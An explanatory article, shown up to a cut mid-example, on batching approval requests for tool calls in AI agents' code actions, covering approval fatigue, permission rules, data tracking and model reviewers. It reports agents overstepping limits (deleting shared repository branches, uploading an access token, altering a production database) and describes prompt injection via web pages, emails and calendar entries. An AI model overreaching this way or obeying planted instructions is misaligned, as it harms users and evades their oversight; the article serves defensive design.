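# Asking users to approve tool calls from AI-written programs in batches

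## AI-written programs, tool calls and the request for approval

An AI agent is software in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, chooses actions and ordinary code carries them out. An agent might read files, query a database, run commands on a computer or send email. Some of those actions are hard to undo, so many agents ask the user first. Batched approval lets them ask less often. The system runs the agent's work as far as it can without permission, asks the user about all the waiting actions at once, and then continues or stops depending on the answer. This suits agents that act by writing short programs, because a program can set out many actions in advance.

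### Calling tools one at a time

A language model by itself only produces text. A developer who wants it to act supplies a list of *tools*, which are functions in ordinary software, each with a name, a description and a specification of the inputs it accepts. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, describes the exchange. The model outputs a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments, the inputs for that call, such as a recipient's address. The developer's application runs the tool and returns the result. The model receives the result and produces another request or a final answer. Most systems write these requests in JSON, a plain-text notation for structured data.

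*Coding or Cheating?* (2026), an investigation of coding agents, uses the word *harness* for the code around the model that runs this loop. The model never executes anything itself, so the harness can always ask a person before executing what the model requests.

The loop is slow for repetitive work because every result goes back through the model. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of a manager who wants to know which members of a 20-person team overspent their travel budgets. The agent makes 20 calls for expense records, which add about 2,000 lines of flights, hotels and meals to the model's *context*, the text it reads before each new output. A model can request several independent calls in one response, which saves some round trips, but all the results still enter the context, and a call that needs an earlier result has to wait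 for another response.

### Code actions

A *code action* is a short program that the model writes to carry out a task by calling tools. For the travel budgets, the model writes a Python script that loops over the team, adds up each person's expenses and compares the total with the limit. When the script reaches a tool call, it pauses, the application runs the tool, and the result goes to the script instead of the model. The model reads only the script's final output, which lists the two or three people over the limit.

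The idea predates the commercial products. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) traces it to research in which models wrote Python to do arithmetic. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) argued for using code in agents generally in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*. They tested 17 models on 82 tasks that needed several tools. Compared with JSON or plain text, code raised the success rate by up to 20 percentage points and took up to 30% fewer actions. Most of the openly available models failed nearly every task in any format, so the stronger models accounted for the gain.

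*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on 14 models released between November 2024 and July 2026. Code matched or beat JSON for 11 of them. The three exceptions were OpenAI models that wrote line breaks incorrectly, so their longer scripts crashed. The benchmark's tools were stand-ins that contacted no real service, so it tested whether models could write correct calls, not whether they could finish real work. Patel and colleagues add that JSON calling is still the dominant interface in deployed systems.

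How much a code action saves depends on the task. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* (the company's name for the technique) reports that the model's billed input fell by roughly 38% on a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, at the same accuracy. On airline, retail and telecom tasks that needed only one or two calls per turn, the cost rose by about 8% and the scores did not change. Code actions save money when a task needs many similar calls, which is also when users tire of being asked about every call.

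### Internal code and external calls

Suppose a user asks an agent to send out the agendas for tomorrow's meetings. The calendar holds three meetings, each with one agenda file and four attendees. The model might write this:

```python
meetings = list_meetings(day="tomorrow")
for meeting in meetings:
    agenda = read_file(meeting["agenda_file"])
    subject = "Agenda: " + meeting["title"]
    for person in meeting["attendees"]:
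        send_email(to=person,
                   subject=subject,
                   body=agenda)
```

This program calls three tools, `list_meetings`, `read_file` and `send_email`. It lists the meetings once, reads three files and sends twelve emails, for a total of 16 calls. It runs the two loops, creates the subject line and picks out the attendees in its own memory.

*QUASAR* (Mell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a programming language for code actions, builds on this split. An *external call* is a call from the program to a tool that reads or changes something outside the program. *Internal code* is the rest of the program, including loops, conditions and data handling, and has no effect on the outside world. Under the paper's strict definition, even printing a message counts as an effect.

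Only external calls need permission, because only they have consequences. If the program builds a wrong subject line and the harness then discards the program, no harm is done. A bug in a loop does harm only when it leads to a call, such as an email to the wrong person, and by then the call contains the actual address. It is therefore better to show users the waiting call than the source code, where they would see only `to=person` and have to work out who that will be.

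The argument holds only if the internal code is isolated from external systems. Ordinary Python can delete files or open network connections without using any tool on the developer's list, and a harness that checks only tool calls would miss this. The environment therefore has to enforce the isolation. In OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling*, the model's JavaScript runs in an environment with no direct network access, no general file system and no way to start other programs, so it can reach external systems only through tools. If an agent runs its scripts directly on the user's machine, the harness has to treat each whole script as one external call.

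### Mistakes and injected instructions

Approval exists to stop two sorts of harmful call: those that come from the model's own mistakes and those that an outsider has planted.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 post about its coding agent, gives examples of mistakes from an internal incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another attempted changes to a production database. Anthropic attributes these to overeagerness, where the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would have allowed. It distinguishes this from plain misunderstanding, such as mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. The meeting program could go wrong in either way. One "attendee" might be a mailing list for the whole company, or an agenda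 file might contain private notes about a colleague's pay.

*Prompt injection* means instructions hidden in data that an agent reads, meant to change what it does. A web page might contain an instruction to send the user's files to a stranger. The attack works because a model receives its user's request and the web page as one stream of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argues that the technology inherently does not distinguish instructions from data. It likens the model to a "confusable deputy", a trusted party that someone with fewer rights can trick into using its powers on their behalf. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reported the agency's warning that developers may never be able to rule the attack out completely.

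Code actions somewhat reduce the risk from instructions hidden in files. The model wrote the meeting program before any agenda was opened, and the program passes each agenda's text directly from `read_file` to `send_email`. A hidden instruction in an agenda therefore cannot change the program, and attendees would only see it as text in the email. But a model that had read a document containing hidden instructions earlier in the conversation could write a harmful program. An attacker who can add a name to a calendar entry doesn't need a hidden instruction, because the program emails the agenda to everyone on the list. In both cases the harm requires an external call, so a person who reads the call's arguments has a chance to refuse it.

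Anthropic lists one other cause, a model pursuing its own goal, but said in March 2026 that it did not see this in practice. A refusal blocks the call whatever the cause.

### Approval requests and approval fatigue

An *approval request* is the harness's question to the user about one or more external calls. It comes in the agent loop after the model's output and before execution. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes the usual per-tool settings: allow every use, ask each time, or forbid the tool.

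Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 production agent systems asked users for approval during a run as of April 2026. Most of the 15 ask about one command or call at a time. Claude Code asks about each shell command, the general-purpose agent Manus about each terminal command, and ChatGPT's Actions feature about each call to an outside service. Devin, a coding agent, asks the user to approve a plan instead. The survey's example of grouping several related operations under one decision is IsolateGPT, a research design. The survey's count of 15 is based on public documentation, so it could miss mechanisms that vendors don't disclose.

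Claude Code, one of the most prominent systems, has since changed its default. Since 14 August, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have sent calls to an automated classifier instead of the user, and most other Claude apps were due to follow from late October (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Manual approval returns if the classifier blocks three calls in a row or twenty in a session. Wang, Li and Tian had treated the industry's reliance on people as strong evidence that agents need them. Anthropic's change weakens that evidence but does not affect their description of the older design, which users can still choose.

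Anthropic made the change largely because of *approval fatigue*, the loss of attention that comes from answering many approval requests. Wang, Li and Tian observe that a single instruction to reorganise a program's login code can set off dozens of requests, each of which interrupts the developer's other work. Users come to click "approve" by habit; Anthropic reports that they accept 97% of requests in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* adds that users can't start a large task and walk away if they have to approve every file change and command. Some users respond by turning the requests off altogether, which also removes the oversight.

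Asking more questions therefore does not necessarily improve safety. The share of harmful calls that approval stops is the share the system asks about, multiplied by the *catch rate*, the share of harmful calls that a reviewer refuses when asked. Suppose one system asks about every call, and its tired users refuse one harmful call in ten. It stops 10% of harmful calls. Another system asks about only half the harmful calls, but its users refuse four in ten of those, so it stops 20%. If users are no more attentive when asked less often, the second system stops fewer harmful calls than the first.

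### Sixteen stops

Python runs the meeting program in order and waits at each tool until a result comes back. If every external call needs approval, the run goes like this:

| Stop | Call that waits for the user |
|---|---|
| 1 | List tomorrow's meetings |
| 2 | Read the first agenda |
| 3–6 | Email it to four people |
| 7 | Read the second agenda |
| 8–11 | Email it to four people |
| 12 | Read the third agenda |
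| 13–16 | Email it to four people |

For *m* meetings with *a* attendees each, the number of stops is 1 + *m* + *ma*. Ten meetings with eight attendees each would take 91 stops.

Stopping for approval also fits badly with the way current products run code actions. In Anthropic's version, a pending call times out after about four minutes without a result. If the user leaves the desk at stop 9, the program has already sent five of the twelve emails, and if the model responds to the error by rerunning the whole program, those five people get a second copy. Anthropic accordingly considers tools that need immediate user feedback between calls a weak fit for the technique. OpenAI lets an approval rule pause a program, but recommends direct calls by default for writes and other approval-sensitive actions, "to preserve a clear authorization boundary". Under that advice, the model would send the twelve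 emails through direct calls instead of the program. The boundary would be clearer, but the model would have to copy each agenda into four separate requests, and a harness that requires approval for every call would still prompt the user twelve times for the emails.

Much of the waiting comes from the order of execution rather than the task. Mell and colleagues point out that traditional languages block until the user has approved each action, so the requests come one at a time. Once the program has read the first agenda, it has everything it needs for all four emails about that meeting, and none of them depends on the result of another. But Python does not reach the second email until the user has answered the request for the first.

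## Deciding which calls need a person's approval

Some of the sixteen stops in the meeting program are unnecessary whatever order they come in. Listing tomorrow's meetings, for example, changes nothing, and few users would refuse it. Before grouping calls into one approval request, a system can run the safe ones, block those the user would never allow, and leave only the rest for the user to decide.

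The user can't stop a harmful call that never appears on their list. Suppose a filter blocks a share *b* of harmful calls and passes a share *q* to the user, who catches a share *c* of those. The system then stops *b* + *qc* of all harmful calls, and 1 − *b* − *q* run without anyone seeing them. A filter is worth having if that unseen share is small, or if a shorter list makes the user attentive enough to raise *c*.

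### Effect labels

The simplest filter goes by what a tool does.

| Effect | Example | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | Open a file | Run |
| Makes a reversible change | Edit a file that has a saved earlier version | Run |
| Makes an irreversible change | Delete the only copy of a file | Ask |
| Sends data out | Send an email | Ask |

Products already work roughly this way. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) describes GitHub's Copilot Chat, which runs read-only calls by itself and asks the user to approve the others. Claude Code's auto mode also lets the agent edit files inside the current project, because version control keeps the earlier versions.

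Effect labels are easy to apply and predictable, but they describe a tool rather than a particular call. Opening a bank statement is a read, yet the user may not want the agent to see it. Some reads also send data out. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Flowsh* that fetching a public web page is usually harmless unless the address contains confidential data, since the request sends the address to the server.

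Someone also has to assign the labels, and an agent may have access to hundreds of tools from many suppliers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan measured how well a language model assigns labels. Three people labelled 120 tools from their names, descriptions and input formats. On the 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine the instructions, the model matched the people's main label 90% of the time and their full set of labels 69%.

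Yan then simulated a rule forbidding each kind of action. The model's errors let through 14% of the tools the rule should have stopped. Sending low-confidence cases to the user reduced this only to 11%, because most errors were high-confidence. The test set deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the error rate on ordinary ones may be lower. Even so, it makes sense for a person to check the labels of any tool the harness will run without asking.

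### Standing rules

A *standing rule* sets in advance whether the harness allows a kind of call, forbids it, or asks the user. A user who keeps giving the same answer can write it as a rule once, and the harness will apply it every time.

People tend to write these rules too broadly. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as broad. If an agent runs its scripts directly on the user's machine, a rule that allows Python allows every code action the model writes. Auto mode suspends such rules while it is on.

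People might find it easier to set good rules about everyday consequences than about commands. Yan tested this with 113 US residents who did not work in software. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, covering email, a trip to the airport and tidying up afterwards. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions. In the other 7, the assistant overreached by trying to call the airport, buy travel insurance and a lounge pass, delete an old timesheet, read bank transactions and private messages, and post publicly that the user was travelling.

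One group judged every action. Another judged only the actions that a language model had not already allowed. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" beforehand for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Five actions fit none of these categories and ran automatically for the third group.

| | Judged every action | Model reviewed first | Set rules |
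|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The rules cut requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but the people who set them blocked less overreach than those who judged every action. The difference was 20.1 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The time saving was too small to distinguish from chance. All three groups reported feeling similarly in control.

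Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so most of the rules only postponed the decision. In the terms used above, *b* was 13%, *q* was 81% and *c* was only 33%, compared with 60% for the people who judged every action. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 themselves.

It is unclear why they approved so much. The "never" rules had already removed some of the actions that people most disliked, which would lower the catch rate on the rest, but this cannot explain the whole gap. To match the rate of the people who judged everything, the group would have had to stop about 146 of the 245 overreaching actions. The "never" rules stopped 31, which left about 115 for participants to refuse, but they refused only 66. Setting rules may have made people feel that the system had already screened the actions,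 though the study did not test this.

The simulation involved no real money or data, and Yan defined overreach by the assigned tasks rather than by what participants wanted. Of the people who judged every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport, so many of them probably thought the call was useful. Yan also added participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended, although the gap was slightly larger, at 25.0 points, in the original random sample.

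Three of the four broad categories contained both required and overreaching actions, which made firm rules for them unattractive. Narrower rules, such as one allowing messages to a particular person, might work better. Users also need a way to withdraw these rules. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found that only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. None of the 21 fully combined low user effort, formally defined rules and enforcement that does not depend on an AI model's judgement.

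### Predicting answers from past ones

Since writing rules takes effort, a system could try to infer them. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant. For each piece of data a tool requested, participants chose to always share it, share it this time, refuse this time or never share it. The researchers then gave a language model each person's earlier answers and predictions based on people who had answered similarly.

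The model predicted 85.1% of the "always" and "never" decisions correctly. It wrongly granted 15.2% of the requests that people had refused. Its most confident predictions were 94.4% accurate but covered only 25.9% of the requests. Accuracy rose from 66.9% with no past answers to 77.7% with answers from one to four earlier tasks.

A cautious system could therefore answer about a quarter of such requests alone and get roughly one in eighteen wrong. The figures may be optimistic for harder cases, because the test excluded all decisions that participants made for one occasion only. They also cover only data sharing, not actions such as deleting files.

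A larger problem is that people's past answers are not always good. When participants in the study mistakenly believed that a tool needed some piece of data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. A predictor trained on such answers will repeat the mistake. In Claude Code, where users accept 97% of requests, a program that always answered yes would predict users' answers with 97% accuracy without blocking any calls.

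### Trust labels

Effect labels and most standing rules don't depend on where a call's arguments came from. They treat an email address that the user typed the same as one that a stranger put in a calendar invitation. *Information-flow control*, a technique from computer security, distinguishes the two by labeling data and keeping the labels attached as a program uses the data.

Kolluri and colleagues use two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label lists the people who may read it. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label. With ⊔ for "combined with":

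- T ⊔ U = U
- {Ana, Ben, Carla} ⊔ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}

The model's context also has a label. Once the model reads an untrusted web page, its context becomes untrusted, and so does every call it writes afterwards.

A policy then sets limits for each tool, with π₀ for the context in which the model chose the call and πᵢ for the call's i-th argument. Let ℓ be the label of that context and ℓ₁ … ℓₙ the labels of the arguments. The call complies with the policy, and needs no approval, if ℓ ⊑ π₀ and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every argument, where ⊑ means "no more restricted than". The harness blocks any other call or asks the user about it.

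Two policies cover most tools. The *trusted action* policy allows a call only if untrusted data influenced neither the decision to make it nor any argument that matters. The *permitted flow* policy allows a call to send data only to people who already have permission to read it. A tool that sends data out needs to satisfy only one of these policies. Both rest on a distinction that *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) draws between information and authority. A document can supply facts for a decision without gaining the right to approve anything.

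If the labels and policies are correct, hidden instructions cannot trigger a forbidden call. But this guarantee does not cover mistakes. If the user asks an agent to delete old drafts and it deletes the current ones, the call still complies with the policies, and no untrusted data influenced it. Kolluri and colleagues therefore say that data tracking can replace human approval only for security purposes.

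### Following data through a program

Code actions suit data tracking because the program specifies how each value reaches each call. When a model instead copies a value from its context into a new request, the harness cannot determine which parts of the context influenced the value, so it has to treat all of them as influences.

CaMeL, a system from 2025, takes advantage of this. As Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026) explain in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, an isolated model writes a program in a modified form of Python, and a special interpreter tracks the data as the program runs. According to *SPA* (2026), a paper on securing long-lived agents, each value carries a record of its origin and of who may receive it, and CaMeL checks this record against a separate policy for each tool. The protection therefore depends on the quality of those policies. CaMeL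 also has to plan the whole task before it sees any results. Stanley and colleagues cite a score of 0% for it on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks often take unexpected turns.

Their own system, GAAP, lets the model revise its plan. The model writes the plan in a simple language of tool calls and if-statements. GAAP tags each private item, such as a passport number or the contents of a file, and passes the tag on to anything the program derives from that item. It also tracks conditions, because a program that emails someone only when a salary exceeds a limit reveals something about the salary even if the email never mentions it. Before tagged data leaves, GAAP checks whether the user has allowed that item to go to that recipient. If it finds no decision, it prompts the user for one and can store the answer.

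On 100 tasks, storing the answers reduced requests from 3.8 to 1.5 per task, and from 57 to 7 on one task. The sample favoured stored answers, because 80 of the tasks were variations on the other 20. GAAP blocked every data-theft attack in the test, but it nearly tripled model costs and took 188 seconds per task, compared with 28 for an unprotected agent. It guards only against disclosure, so it would not stop a program from deleting files.

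For the meeting program, GAAP would ask about at least twelve pairs of agenda and recipient on the first run. If the agenda for a weekly meeting stays in the same file, the next week's run would need no new permission for the same people. But if someone has since added a private note to the file, the note would go out under the old permission.

A harness can also check the program before it starts. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) does this with a type checker, a tool that verifies how a program uses its data. The type checker rejects programs that break a policy, so they fail before sending anything.

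Shell commands are harder to analyse in advance, because one command can start many other programs. Kim and colleagues' Flowsh instead watches which files and network addresses a command uses as it runs. It keeps the command's file changes in a separate layer. If any of them breaks the policy, the user approves or refuses all of them together, and until then they can be undone. Network requests cannot be undone, so Flowsh blocks any that break the policy, and the agent can ask to try again.

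Flowsh reduced approvals per completed task by a factor of 5.8 on office work and 22.5 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, compared with a permissive sandbox that required approval for everything it could not guarantee to be safe. But agents using Flowsh completed fewer tasks, by 7.9 percentage points on office work and 9.7 on Terminal-Bench.

### Measuring how often an agent has to ask

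Data tracking reduces approval requests only if the agent's calls comply with the policy, and an agent that isn't given the policy may break it needlessly. Kolluri and colleagues built an agent called Prudentia that takes the policy into account when planning. Its model is given the label of its own context and the policy of each tool. Untrusted results stay in sealed variables, which the model can pass to tools without reading. Before the model opens one, it has to explain why and list the calls it plans to make next.

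The researchers proposed two measures of how much such an agent relies on people. Both use *v*(τ), the number of calls in a run τ that do not comply with the policy and so need a "human in the loop" (HITL). For *n* tasks with runs τ₁ … τₙ:

HITL load = Σ *v*(τᵢ), summed over the tasks that the agent completed

TCR@*k* = (number of tasks completed with *v*(τᵢ) ≤ *k*) / *n*

TCR stands for task completion rate. Suppose an agent attempts four tasks, fails one, and completes the others with 0, 1 and 5 requests. Its HITL load is 6. TCR@0, the share of tasks it completes without any help, is 25%. TCR@1 is 50% and TCR@5 is 75%.

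Kolluri and colleagues tested Prudentia on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. They compared it with a basic agent that asked about every consequential call, the same agent with data tracking, and Fides, an earlier agent that also hides untrusted results in variables. With OpenAI's GPT-5 as the model, they found:

| Agent | HITL load | Completed without requests (TCR@0) | Completed with unlimited requests |
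|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 52.0 | 35.1% | 72.3% |
| Basic with data tracking | 40.4 | 43.4% | 72.3% |
| Fides | 41.3 | 57.1% | 78.9% |
| Prudentia | 7.3 | 72.7% | 80.0% |

Prudentia needed about a seventh as many approval requests as the basic agent and completed more tasks. The advantage depends on the model. With the older GPT-4o, Prudentia's load was 23.8 against 7.8 for Fides, and both completed fewer tasks than the basic agent. Because of the added planning, GPT-4o runs also cost roughly four to ten times as much with Prudentia as with basic data tracking.

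AgentDojo is an easy test of how well an agent avoids interrupting users, because even the basic agent averaged less than one approval request per completed task with GPT-5. The meeting program alone would produce twelve requests. The evaluation also assumes that users stop every attack they see, so it measures how often an agent requests approval but not how well people judge those requests.

### Endorsing data instead of approving calls

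Part of Prudentia's saving comes from a different kind of question. Suppose the user asks an agent to work through a ten-item to-do list in an email, and each item requires a consequential call. The email comes from outside, so reading it makes the model's context untrusted. All ten calls then break the trusted action policy, so the user has to approve each one.

Prudentia can instead ask the user to *endorse* the email before the model reads it. If the user agrees, Prudentia relabels the email as trusted, the context stays trusted, and the ten calls run without separate approvals.

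A user who endorses an email vouches for everything in it before seeing any of the calls that the model will write in response, whereas a user who approves a call accepts one action with known arguments. If the user overlooks a malicious item on the list, the policy check will not catch it, because the data now counts as trusted. The user also loses the chance to spot an ordinary mistake by the model, such as paying the wrong supplier. Both count as one interaction in HITL load, although checking a long email takes more care than checking one call.

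The user could also approve the ten calls as a batch with one answer, and would see the calls themselves. Endorsement is better when the model cannot write later calls until it has seen the results of earlier ones. It works best for short documents from people the user knows. Kolluri and colleagues decided against a similar general permission to treat confidential data as public, because whether the user should share something depends so much on the recipient and the situation.

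### Model reviewers

A *model reviewer* is a language model or classifier that checks calls in place of the user, or before the user sees them. It can apply criteria that are hard to write as fixed rules, such as whether the user's request covers a particular call.

Claude Code's auto mode combines a model classifier with simpler filters. The filters immediately allow read-only calls such as file reads and searches, calls that match the user's own narrow rules, and edits to files inside the project. All other calls, including shell commands, web fetches and calls to outside services, go to the classifier. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and errs on the side of blocking. If it flags a call, it examines the same information again and reasons step by step before it decides.

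The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. The agent's explanations therefore cannot influence its decisions, and instructions hidden in a web page do not reach it. But it also cannot determine whether the agent found a job number in a database or made it up.

Anthropic tested the March 2026 version on 10,000 ordinary calls by its employees and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. The classifier blocked 0.4% of the ordinary calls and missed 17% of the harmful ones. The quick decision alone missed 6.6% of the harmful calls but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones, so the second look prevents needless blocks but lets more harmful calls through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. The 17% figure is rough because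 it comes from only 52 cases, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. People miss harmful calls too, and in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the testers blocked far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode did.

Most blocks never reach the user. The agent receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to continue, or asks the user directly. After repeated blocks, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or ends the process if the agent is running without a user interface. Some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, stay blocked even if the user agrees to them in the conversation, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

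A model reviewer can also pass doubtful calls to the user, as it did for one group in Yan's study. The model allowed 8 of the 18 actions, which cut the number of requests by 44%, and referred the other 10 to participants. Those 10 included all 7 actions that overreached, but participants approved nearly half of these. The test covered only 18 scripted actions, but this arrangement looks more promising than asking users to write broad rules.

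Users should at least know when a model is deciding for them. Michael and Roesner examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that the agents tended either to ask for approval very often or to let a model decide with little explanation. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even with one tool set to "Needs approval".

### The twelve emails

Effect labels alone can shorten the meeting program's list. The harness runs `list_meetings` and the three `read_file` calls without asking, which leaves twelve emails to approve. Letting the reads run is reasonable as long as their results stay inside the program. If the agendas went back to the model, the company hosting the model would receive private text, and any instructions hidden in the agendas could affect the next program.

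The other filters could clear some of the emails, but they would miss plausible errors. A rule allowing mail to colleagues would also allow mail to a company-wide list. Data tracking could clear every email to someone who already has access to the agenda, but it would not catch the program sending that person the wrong agenda. A reviewer that cannot see tool results could not check whether an address came from the calendar. Since nobody can unsend an email, the harness in this example asks the user to approve all twelve.

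For *m* meetings with *a* attendees each, running the reads without asking removes 1 + *m* stops and leaves *ma*. This removes a quarter of the stops in the small example. With ten meetings and eight attendees each, it removes only 11 of 91, so the user still has to answer 80 separate requests.

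## Collecting pending calls into one request

When Python runs the meeting program, the user has to approve its twelve emails one at a time, although none depends on another. To put several waiting calls into one request, a system has to run the program's steps in a different order from the one the model wrote, without changing what the program does.

### Pausing and replaying a program

Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works* describes one way to handle approvals while keeping Python's order of execution. Code Mode, the company's system for code actions, stops at a call that needs approval and shows the user the call and its arguments. If the user approves, it runs the same program again from the beginning. Calls that have already run return their recorded results instead of running again, the approved call runs for the first time, and the program continues to the next call that needs approval.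 The user can therefore answer long after being asked. But each run produces at most one request, so even if reads need no approval, the meeting program would take 12 requests and 13 runs.

In Code Mode, a call waiting for approval returns no provisional result, so nothing after it can run. Batching requires a way to continue past a call that has no result yet.

### Running a program by rewriting it

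Quasar, the language that Mell and colleagues designed for code actions, has an interpreter that simplifies a program piece by piece instead of running it from top to bottom, much as a student simplifies 2 × 3 + 4 × 5 by working out either product first. A call waiting for permission holds up only the parts of the program that need its result.

A Quasar program is a list of statements, each of which defines one variable. In simplified form, the grammar is:

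```
program   ::=  statement; ... ; statement; return x
statement ::=  x ← operation
operation ::=  constant               a value such as 5 or "Ana"
            |  y                      another variable
            |  (y1, ..., yn)          a group of variables
            |  item i of y            one member of a group
            |  f(y)                   an external call
            |  if y then A else B     a condition
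            |  fold list, start, A    a loop
            |  ?S                     a call that is still running
```

*A* and *B* stand for blocks, which are themselves small programs. A program defines each variable once and cannot change it afterwards. A *fold* is a loop that carries a value from one item to the next. For example, a fold can add up a list by starting from zero and carrying the running total.

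The internal rules rewrite the program without affecting anything outside it:

| Rule | When it applies | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute | A variable is only a second name for another | Deletes the statement and uses the other name everywhere |
| Select | A statement picks an item from a group | Puts that item in its place |
| Resolve a condition | The condition has become true or false | Keeps the matching block and drops the other |
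| Unroll a loop | The list has become a value | Replaces the loop with one copy of its block per item |

Unrolling needs only the list. The carried value can still be missing, and so can the results of any calls inside the block.

The only external rule replaces a call with its result once the tool has returned one. The harness must first start the call, which it can do only if the call is *dispatchable*, meaning that all its arguments are values. An email whose `body` is still the variable `agenda` is not dispatchable until the text of the agenda replaces the variable.

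The grammar has no operation for joining two strings or looking up a meeting's title, so formally these are also calls to Python functions. They have no effect outside the program, so a harness can treat them as internal code. Opal, the earlier scripting language that Quasar builds on (Mell, Kallas and colleagues, 2025, *Opportunistically Parallel Lambda Calculus*), runs ordinary functions like these immediately.

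### Why the order of rewriting does not matter

Usually, several rewrite rules apply in several places. The interpreter can apply them in any order because the rules are *confluent*, meaning that the order does not change the result.

Mell and colleagues proved that, in the small formal language underneath Opal, any two complete runs of a program end in the same final program. Suppose a program allows two different steps, *s* and *t*. Each step either replaces one statement with new ones or replaces one variable's name with another, and two such changes in different places give the same text in either order. Taking *s* and then *t* therefore gives the same program as taking *t* and then *s*. Applying this argument repeatedly proves the result for complete runs.

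The proof treats the results of external calls as fixed. Two runs can still differ if a tool returns a random number, but the order of rewriting adds no further variation. The proof also assumes that a call's behaviour depends only on its arguments, which is often false for tools that change state.

Confluence ensures that wherever the interpreter begins in a program, the same calls are waiting when it runs out of internal steps, so the user gets the same approval request. It also ensures that if the program finishes, Opal makes exactly the external calls that ordinary execution would make, so no email is missing, repeated or added.

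Some ways of running code out of order lack this property. *Lazy evaluation*, which some languages use, computes a value only when something else needs it. Nothing in the meeting program uses the result of `send_email`, so a lazy interpreter might send no emails. Opal and Quasar instead take every step they can, which Mell and colleagues call *opportunistic evaluation*.

The guarantee does not cover programs that never finish. If a model writes an endless loop followed by a call that sends an email, Python never reaches the call, but opportunistic evaluation can run it. Quasar avoids this problem because its only loop is the fold, which stops at the end of its list. A harness that also allows `while` loops needs a time limit, or it could wait forever for the internal code to stop.

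### The approval loop

The batched-approval algorithm has an inner loop, which rewrites the program `P` until no further rewriting is possible, and an outer loop, which interacts with the user. The set `running` contains the calls that have started but whose results are not yet in `P`.

```
run_internal(P, running):
    repeat:
        if a call in running has returned:
            replace that call in P with its result
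            remove it from running
        else if an internal rule applies to P:
            apply it
        else if running is empty:
            return P

run_with_approval(P):
    P = run_internal(P, no calls)
    while P has dispatchable calls:
        batch = every dispatchable call in P
        ask the user about batch
        if the user refuses:
            stop
        start every call in batch
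        P = run_internal(P, batch)
    return P
```

If some calls are still running and no internal rule applies, the inner loop waits. It returns only when every call in the batch has finished and the program cannot proceed. A round is one pass through the outer loop.

The first line of `run_with_approval` is an addition to the algorithm printed by Mell and colleagues, which begins by looking for dispatchable calls. A program that opens with a loop over a fixed list of names has no dispatchable calls until an internal rule unrolls the loop, so the printed version would stop before doing anything.

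*There is no Fork* (Marlow, Brandy and colleagues, 2014) describes nearly the same loop for reading data in Haxl, a system Facebook used for its spam and malware detection rules. Haxl runs a program until it can go no further without more data, fetches everything the program is waiting for, and repeats. In 10,000 runs of one common type of request, the median run made 18 fetches in 3 rounds, and 95% of runs took at most 4 rounds. One run made 2,793 fetches, yet no run took more than 11 rounds. With batching turned off, each fetch took a separate round.

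Those programs were mostly short rules that only read data, so the figures do not apply directly to agents that send and delete things. The figures do show that a real program can make many calls, few of which have to wait for one another.

Haxl later stopped using rounds. According to the release notes on Stackage, a collection of Haskell software, version 2 resumes each part of a program as soon as its data arrives. The program no longer has to wait for the slowest fetch before continuing. This approach would be worse for approvals, because the harness might interrupt the user again each time a result came in.

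### Three rounds for sixteen calls

Suppose every call in the meeting program needs approval. At the start, the interpreter can't unroll the outer loop because it has no list of meetings. The only dispatchable call is `list_meetings(day="tomorrow")`, so the first request contains just that call.

When the calendar data arrives, the interpreter unrolls the outer loop into three copies. Each meeting comes with its attendees, so it unrolls the inner loops too. The first meeting's part of the program now looks like this:

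```python
agenda_1 = read_file("budget.txt")
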